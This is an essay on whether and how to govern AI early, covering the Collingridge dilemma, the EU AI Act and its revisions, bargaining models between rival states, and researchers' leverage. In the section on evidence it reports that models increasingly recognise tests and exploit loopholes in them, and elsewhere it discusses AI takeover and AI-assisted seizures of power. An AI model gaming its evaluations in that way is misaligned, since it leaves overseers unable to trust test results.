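# Debating AI governance early: the case for it, and proposals to steer AI toward benefit rather than conflict

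## What is AI governance, and what counts as early?

AI governance is the steering of how artificial intelligence is developed and used, by any means, including laws, treaties, technical standards, AI companies' internal rules, research funding and public votes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, is about as broad in scope, covering norms and institutions as well as laws. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that policies can enable as well as restrict, by creating incentives or the right conditions. A government is governing AI when it pays for research into safer AI as well as when it bans a product.

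Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As the technology advances, a model that is at the frontier this year may not be next year. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and nobody has built it yet. One much-discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so progress accelerates. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention, which has not happened. The broader definition is more useful for a debate about timing because it treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, which researchers can try to measure.

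Companies currently make most of the decisions that shape AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) describes the international response as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, while a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none.

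### Debating, deciding and binding

People who say it is too soon to govern AI and people who say it is nearly too late are often talking about different acts. Debating a question means presenting arguments and evidence to others, which changes nobody's obligations. Deciding it means choosing a course of action and having the power to carry it out, as when a company postpones a release, a ministry funds a laboratory, or several governments sign a declaration. A binding rule goes further by creating a duty, usually with a penalty attached, that remains in force after the people who wrote it are gone.

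Any of these can happen without the others. Campaigners have argued for limits on autonomous weapons since about 2009, and a UN Special Rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons in 2013. These were early and serious arguments, but they had not produced a treaty ban by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Chesterman writes that many governments have since quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons out of sympathy for its cause.

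In the opposite case, a binding rule arrives before people understand much about what it governs. The United States passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984, when few people had a computer at home. Read literally, the act threatened jail for sharing a password with one's spouse. If people had only debated an equally broad rule in 1984, nobody would have faced that threat.

So an objection to early rules does not automatically apply to early debate. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates for a new technology can lock early assumptions into law. That is a strong objection to detailed statutes, a weaker one to decisions that their makers can reverse next month, and a very weak one to discussion. But debate can also substitute for action indefinitely. According to Chesterman, technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

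### Where the steering can happen

An AI model passes through several stages on its way into ordinary life, and different people hold the wheel at each.

AI governance begins with the choice of what to research. *Advanced AI Governance* lists about ten paths that researchers have proposed toward advanced AI, including simulating human brains, giving systems a robotic body, combining today's neural networks with older symbolic methods, and scaling up existing techniques with more data and computing power. Scaling has drawn the most sustained attention, though that wasn't inevitable. Public funding and government purchasing often shape a technology long before it is profitable. Changing direction is easy at that stage, but people also know the least then about where each direction leads.

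The next stage is training, in which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusts the model until it performs well. Large training runs need so much hardware that only a few organisations can carry them out, and governments can in principle see who they are. This makes the size of a run an appealing but imperfect trigger for regulation. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who work on an international AI safety report backed by 30 countries, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the striking gains of that year had come largely without larger runs. Developers had instead improved models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A rule based only on the size of the run would have missed much of this progress.

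Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally, within the company that built it, or publicly, by releasing it to outsiders. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developing a powerful model and using it internally can endanger the public even before release. It asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast their next models' abilities so that they avoid building ones their safeguards cannot handle.

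After public deployment, a company can still alter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

After that the technology spreads through the economy, and employers, hospitals, schools, courts and armies each make their own decisions about it. Existing law governs much of its use, sometimes awkwardly. Maritime law long defined a ship as a manned vessel, and many states make it an offence to leave a car unattended, so legislators have to amend both before autonomous ships and cars can operate freely. Problems also become visible at this stage. Many of the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, became known only after millions of people had it.

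### Four meanings of "early"

"Early" can refer to four different deadlines.

1. Before the capability exists. Nobody can test the system, so the debate runs on forecasts and analogies.
2. Before wide use. The system exists and testers can examine it, but few people rely on it.
3. Before entrenchment, the state in which a technology or arrangement has become too costly to change. Wide use and entrenchment often arrive together, but they need not. People can drop a popular app in a week, while a military system with a handful of users may be very hard to remove once a country's defence plans assume it. This deadline is the one at issue in the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known.
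4. Before anyone knows who will win. This one concerns interests. A company or state that might end up behind has a reason to accept limits on the leader and a promise to share the gains. Once the leader is obvious, the leader has much less reason to agree.

These deadlines can fall years apart, as the automation of AI research shows. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If a debate had opened that week on whether a company may let AI build its successor unaided, it would have been early relative to the capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The debate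 would also have been early relative to public use, because the models in question were unreleased.

Inside Anthropic, the same debate would have come late. The company had finished training three successive unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive as they were unaided. METR warned that such self-reports are hard to interpret, and 12 may be far too high. But people who believe anything close to that figure will be reluctant to give up the tool, which is how it starts to become entrenched. It was still unclear which of several companies would win, but most governments have no frontier developer on their territory and already know that the winner will not be based there.

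### From Wiener to Bletchley

The debate was under way before the technology existed, as a lecture by the mathematician Norbert Wiener shows. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, disputed the idea that a machine can do only what its maker put into it. Wiener cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Because machines act faster than people can follow, he argued, human criticism of them may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". He concluded that people's understanding of machines has to grow in step with the machines' performance. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also rejected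 the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, emphasized the opposite. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, his term for what people now call superintelligence. By "early" he meant soon. The paper makes the original argument for recursive self-improvement. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. As James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine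 may be the last thing we ever invent*, writers who repeat that line usually drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the explosion.

Good's timing was off. In a passage recorded on the quotation site organism.earth, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Rules written around that date would have come decades too soon. The structure of his argument has aged much better than his forecast, which illustrates how debate held before a capability exists can produce lasting arguments even though it may not predict when the capability will arrive.

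For half a century, mostly academics and novelists discussed the subject. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership in 2014, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter signed by thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. The signers called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial and proposed no restrictions. Two years later the institute gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles. Under these, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, systems designed to improve themselves should be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.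 Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, signed them. Such a promise required very little of a company in 2017, because none had anything close to the systems it described.

Governments became involved after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A public letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs, and that November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit led to new AI safety institutes on several continents, but governments' interest in safety was fragile. Chesterman recounts that within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed, and "action" had replaced "safety" in the title of the follow-up meeting.

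### AI in December 2026

AI systems have changed a great deal since Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues reported that between January and August 2025, the length of software and research tasks that the best AI could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. Stronger models have followed, and AI agents, which plan and carry out long pieces of work with software tools, now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible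 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident on that point, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The strongest models have not been released. The acceleration shows up when they are included on the graph, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who plotted only the released models could still argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace had not changed.

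## What is lost by waiting?

The best-known argument for starting early is the Collingridge dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that by the time people know what harm a technology does, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge's example of the car shows both parts of the dilemma, the early lack of information and the later lack of power. Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is slow because roads, refineries and suburbs have grown up around the car. A technology becomes entrenched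 in this way when changing it means changing the others that depend on it. AI can become entrenched too. A bank that lets AI agents maintain its software for five years may find that nobody on its staff understands the code well enough to take over.

Many writers who quote Collingridge's dilemma leave out his remedy. He thought forecasting a new technology was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, where mistakes would be discovered quickly and cheaply and would do little damage before they were fixed. This favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and maintaining several rival designs at once. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also thought that competition could narrow the choice, because rivals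 race to perfect one design and stop looking at others.

Frontier AI fits much of that description. Its data centres are enormous and expensive, and the leading companies compete mostly by scaling up similar techniques. Collingridge also used electricity to illustrate a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand, consumers use the extra power, and the forecast then looks correct. Anyone who justifies a new data centre by how quickly the last one filled up may be caught in the same circle.

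His remedy shifts the focus of an early debate to how a given decision could be undone, which people can discuss even if they cannot predict what AI will do to schools or armies. A company that publishes a model's weights, for instance, can never take them back.

Croy doubts that this removes the need for forecasts. Correctability costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or whether the mistakes ahead would be bad enough to justify the expense. Sometimes haste is worth the loss of flexibility, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. These are good objections to requiring that every technology be easy to correct. Croy proposes instead that developers keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue, since most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. That seems right for AI,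 about which people in 2026 know far more than anyone knew about cars in 1908. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as a step in this direction. The Act's regulatory sandboxes let companies test systems under supervision, and let authorities halt a test that endangers people.

### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

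Some people who expect superintelligence soon think that alignment is the only urgent problem and that early debate about most other consequences is a waste of effort. They argue that if superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and that if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve everything else.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that waiting is sometimes right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will add little, because later work will far exceed theirs. Nanotechnology and techniques for shaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people learn about them.

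But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group of people might seize control of a country using AI that is powerful but well short of superintelligence. Nobody could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the usurpers would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with human helpers who already hold power. They may be wrong about which danger comes first, but waiting works only if the problems arrive after the AI that could solve them, and supporters of waiting cannot guarantee that.

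Other decisions being made now may last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons, and they expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and some early choices about the internet have been nearly as durable.

But precedents do not always hold. The founders of DeepMind sold it to Google in 2014 on condition that no military would use its technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any human-level AI it built. According to *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the board met once, in 2015. By early 2025 Google had dropped its ban on AI applications likely to cause harm, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The founders had negotiated early, when Google badly wanted their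 company, but Google still abandoned the terms once they became expensive to keep. An early norm is most likely to last if somebody can enforce it, or if breaking it never becomes very profitable.

### How long institutions take

Institutions are slow to build, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would greatly speed up a treaty negotiation. The history of nuclear weapons shows how long the process can take. Nuclear scientists were calling for a worldwide regime as early as 1944, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. In October 1956, 81 nations approved the agency's statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2016). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not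 to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. By then five states had the bomb, and the treaty accepted all five as nuclear powers.

The University of Vienna's historians consider the agency's creation extraordinarily fast diplomacy, though it took three years and eight months from the speech. A negotiation of that length ending today would have begun in April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The best models then did little better than chance on hard science questions, and the technology would have changed greatly by the time negotiators signed the treaty.

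These dates count against early debate in one respect. Most of the delay before 1957 came before the negotiations opened, and the scientists' warnings did not shorten it until a president took up the issue. But when Eisenhower did act, he could build on hopes that others already held. The IAEA's *History* quotes him as saying that the proposal only served to "crystallize a hope that was developing in many minds".

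Choosing and preparing decision-makers also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms normally last for years and that chief executives often stay about as long, so many of the people who will make the decisions in 2029 are already in place or running for office. They will rely on what they learned beforehand, because a minister who has never considered what happens when AI does the research will have little time to start once it does.

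### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, a condition that MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "veil of ignorance". The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

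The claim depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a government values the first tenth of the world's resources more than the last tenth. A simple model sets the value of a share equal to its square root, so a share of zero has a value of 0 and the whole has a value of 1.

- A sure 20% is worth √0.20, or about 0.45.
- A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0, or 0.20.

The sure share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble, which is worth only as much as a guaranteed 4%, because √0.04 is 0.20.

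Suppose, though, that a government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. It values the race at 0.50 and the offer at 0.45, so it refuses. Any party that puts its own chances above about 45% will also refuse, and the bargain will fail.

A larger share might bring that party back. If each party values a share at its square root, a party whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any share above *p*². When both sides agree about the odds, their minimum shares add up to less than the whole, so some split is better for both than racing. If both are overconfident, there may be no such split. For example, if each side believes it has an 80% chance, each demands at least 64%, which is impossible. The same problem arises whenever both put their chances above about 71%.

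*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, does a similar calculation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) The paper uses a steeper curve, in which each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. For two sides that agree on the odds, the table shows how much each model leaves to share after each side gets the least it would accept.

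| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share (square root) | Rival's minimum share (square root) | Left to share out (square root) | Left to share out (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

Forethought also shows that delay tends to shrink the gains even when one side is already ahead. In the square-root model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning leaves 32% to share out. Suppose that by next year its chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The amount left would then be 42% or 18%, which averages 30%. The average falls because a shift toward the underdog adds less than an equal shift toward the leader removes.

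The strength of the argument depends first on what governments want, and also on how far apart the rivals are. A government that values dominance for its own sake, or believes that any surviving rival will eventually destroy it, may value the last tenth of what is at stake as much as the first. It would then value a sure 20% exactly as much as a 20% chance of everything, and would gain nothing from the bargain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that states' willingness to sign may depend sensitively on that lead. Nobody knows how to convert seven months into a probability of winning, but an American government that took it to mean a 90% chance would, on the square-root reckoning, want at least 81% of everything.

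*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing. They are most tempted to speed up by cutting corners when they are evenly matched, which is also when they would gain the most from a deal. That doesn't make a deal likely, since in one of the model's four situations the only stable outcome is a race, even if both governments accept that racing will probably end in ruin.

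Even a signed deal might not hold once the outcome is known. Forethought concedes that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not restrain a state that could take nearly everything by breaking its word. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argued that history is full of stronger parties dishonouring deals. Forethought's suggestions include having both sides grow in step, so that no single breach is decisive, and it is cautiously hopeful that some mixture of methods could work. Enforcement is the weakest part of the case, because the calculation shows why both sides might sign, but the winner would need some other reason to honour the deal.

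Early deals can also be bad. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with share markets, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests time limits and caps on how much anyone can sign away. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

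Companies can make a similar promise with less diplomacy. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donating a significant part of such profits. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a firm that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little expected revenue by signing. If the pledge is for half the windfall, a firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it gives up 0.05% of it on average, while a firm that sees an even chance gives up 25%.

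### Researchers who can still refuse

AI companies currently depend on a small number of people. Brookings' *Researchers united* reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. They say this would have to happen soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI does their work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers likewise believe they have limited time left to earn a premium for their expertise.

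Worker protests have had mixed results so far. According to Lovely, Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after staff protested, and Palantir then took over the work. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but the company signed its Pentagon deal anyway. DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise, the first workers at a frontier AI company to do so, and discussed "research strikes" in which they would quietly stop improving the main products. Lovely thinks workers like these can influence which contracts their employers sign, but does not expect them to turn the companies away from automating research.

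That is a serious limit, since automating research would end their leverage. If METR's November assessment was right, the most important contributions to model training still come from people, who can withhold them. Their influence could also fade for reasons unrelated to automation. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that stock-market listings and competition will end it in about a year. The figure is a guess, but employees who own shares in a newly listed company do have a new reason not to stop its work.

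### Which arguments depend on fast progress

Collingridge developed his argument with cars and power stations in mind, and it would still hold if AI improved no faster than they did. The argument from precedent doesn't depend on speed either, because a bad norm on autonomous weapons would do harm even if the weapons improved slowly.

A four-year negotiation is a problem only if AI changes a lot in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will set off an intelligence explosion this century, perhaps within a decade, and that this could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. At that rate, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

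The bargain depends on the possibility that one winner could take nearly everything. Fast progress makes that more plausible, because a small lead can grow into a large one before the rival catches up. If AI advances slowly and spreads widely, nobody will win outright, and states will have less to insure themselves against. The argument about researchers requires only that AI eventually replaces them, but slow automation would give them years to organise. The danger that problems will arrive before AI can help solve them depends on AI becoming powerful enough to help someone seize a country. That could happen quickly or slowly, but a slower pace would give the public longer to notice and object.

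Nobody can be sure which pace to expect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation would waste little if the intelligence explosion never comes. Waiting for certainty would be like trying to buy home insurance after smelling smoke. The comparison works well for public debate, training officials and drafting treaties that governments may never need. It works less well for a treaty that binds states for decades or a deal that divides up future wealth, because either could do great harm if the forecast behind it were wrong.

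## Can good rules be made before the evidence is in?

Most of the case against acting early is about the great harm a law can do if it rests on a wrong forecast, but waiting can also do harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming too hard to change, and the evidence dilemma includes the same worry about rules.

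Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. There are many documented cases of AI scams and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or damaging they are.

### Aiming at the wrong target

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing, as the making of the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission's draft, published in April 2021, classified AI by use. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and putting heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, credit and policing. Chatbots would have to tell people they were machines, and most other software would face no new rules.

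That approach works when a system has a specific purpose. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write malware and help with homework. The draft had no provisions for such models, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 ten months earlier. National governments were still adding them to the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made the gap obvious. The European Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, and in December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter of binding rules. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

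If the EU had passed the AI Act sooner, the law would have left out general-purpose models, the most important AI of the decade. But because a draft already existed, legislators could add a chapter on them. The duties in that chapter began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Starting from nothing would probably have taken longer, though this can't be tested.

Legislators have since had to catch up again. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, they explain that "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, had spread since they adopted the original. They added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In this case legislators had evidence before they made the rule, but by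 then the apps had already harmed the people in the pictures.

American states offer further support for the objection. At a recent count, 31 had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared those reports with a large catalogue of risks drawn from academic research. The reports discussed benefits more than risks, covered the risks briefly, and only partly matched the catalogue. Migineishvili and colleagues accept that this mismatch doesn't prove the committees wrong, but legislators who relied on the reports would have a limited account of the risks.

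Better research done earlier could help early rules target the right problems. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose controlled experiments in which people use simulations of technologies that do not exist yet. For example, about a decade ago, researchers had people play cooperation games with software agents. People cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. The finding seemed obscure until companies began using AI agents to deal with customers. An obvious weakness of the method is that people predict their own feelings badly, even in familiar situations.

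### Bad rules last too

Once a rule is in force, companies spend money complying with it, regulators hire staff to enforce it, and both have reasons to keep it. A bad rule may then block a better one. The American computer-crime law of 1984 is one example of a law whose broad wording stayed in force after the circumstances it was written for had changed, with the unintended result that people could face jail for sharing a password.

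The AI Act has so far had nearly the opposite problem. Its high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, set out to change the timetable. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that much of the Act applies regardless.

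| Part of the Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In force, with the nudification ban added |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

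Legislators also corrected some of the content. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough weighed heavily on small firms, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps software that only adds convenience out of the high-risk category.

The EU revised the AI Act, a large law, in under eight months, which is some evidence against the idea that early rules are hard to change. But the duties that were delayed most had not yet taken effect, and postponing a duty is easier than repealing one that companies and regulators have organised themselves around. The delay also means job applicants will wait another 16 months for the protection the Act promised them. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so legislators could have to decide again in 2027 whether to postpone the duties.

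Katja Grace, who studies expert forecasts about AI, thinks people worry too much about botched AI rules. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule next to the stakes of regulating it too little, and that most botched rules would simply slow AI down by accident. If there is a sizeable chance that AI kills everyone, she is right about the relative stakes. But some botched rules might instead push development into less careful hands, or give politicians a reason to believe they have dealt with the problem. Delay also harms people, for instance by making new medicines arrive later.

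### Who writes the early rules

Early on, few people outside the leading companies understand the technology, so regulators depend on those companies for information. A large firm can also spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. Sceptics therefore expect early rules to protect the companies already in the lead.

Critics objected when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for a slower pace in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aiden Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and took their pleas as a request for protection from competitors. National Review's editors, quoted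 in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, suspected that regulation would entrench the companies "as virtual utilities".

The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Regulators who read the comments therefore don't hear only from industry. But Tran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, and companies can also lobby off the public record.

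In Europe, incumbents pushed for lighter rules. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against classing general-purpose systems as high-risk. This fits a wider pattern of companies welcoming regulation in theory and resisting it in detail. Waiting would not obviously help, since the leading firms will probably be richer and better connected in five years. The objection is a good reason to fund independent expertise and to spare small firms the heaviest paperwork, but it is not a reason to make the rules later.

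### Did the warnings speed up the race?

A more uncomfortable objection is that early alarm about superintelligence helped create the companies now racing to build it. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, says that two of the company's founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a lecture on AI safety. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they wanted a laboratory safer than DeepMind. Anthropic began as a splinter group that thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, had probably done more than anyone to accelerate the field, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding.

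Founders' accounts of their motives may be self-serving, and much of the technology came from elsewhere. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, the design behind today's language models, were working on translation. Somebody would have scaled it up anyway. Still, three of the leading developers trace their origins to people who took the warnings seriously, and that very likely brought the race forward, though nobody can say whether by one year or ten.

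Someone who became convinced in 2010 that superintelligence was both possible and dangerous had few ways to act on it. With no regulator to petition or treaty to support, the most ambitious option was to build it first and more carefully. The people most likely to find the warnings exciting were also the most able to ignore the caution in them. This is the danger of holding the argument mainly among prospective builders. It applies less now that legislators and voters have joined in, but it still applies to governments. President Trump called the 2026 warnings a hoax, yet he agreed with the people issuing them that AI would be decisive, and concluded that America must win.

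### Treating AI as a normal technology

The best-developed alternative to early control comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025. They separate three things that people often conflate: progress in AI methods, the building of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Only progress in methods has been very fast. Adoption is limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Hospitals and banks adopt technology even more slowly because their mistakes can have serious consequences and they are closely regulated.

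If that is right, society will have time to see harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, to non-proliferation policies, which try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Those policies have to concentrate AI in a few hands, where one leak or bad decision can defeat them. Defences closer to the harm work no matter who has the model. Email providers, for example, can filter phishing messages whether a person, a licensed model or a stolen one wrote them. Such defences are worth having under almost any forecast, which makes them attractive to a government that doesn't know which one to believe.

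Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the scope of their claim. In September 2025 they explained that electricity was also "normal" in their sense, so the word did not mean harmless or minor. That November they published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that if someone soon built and deployed AI that matched people at essentially everything, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

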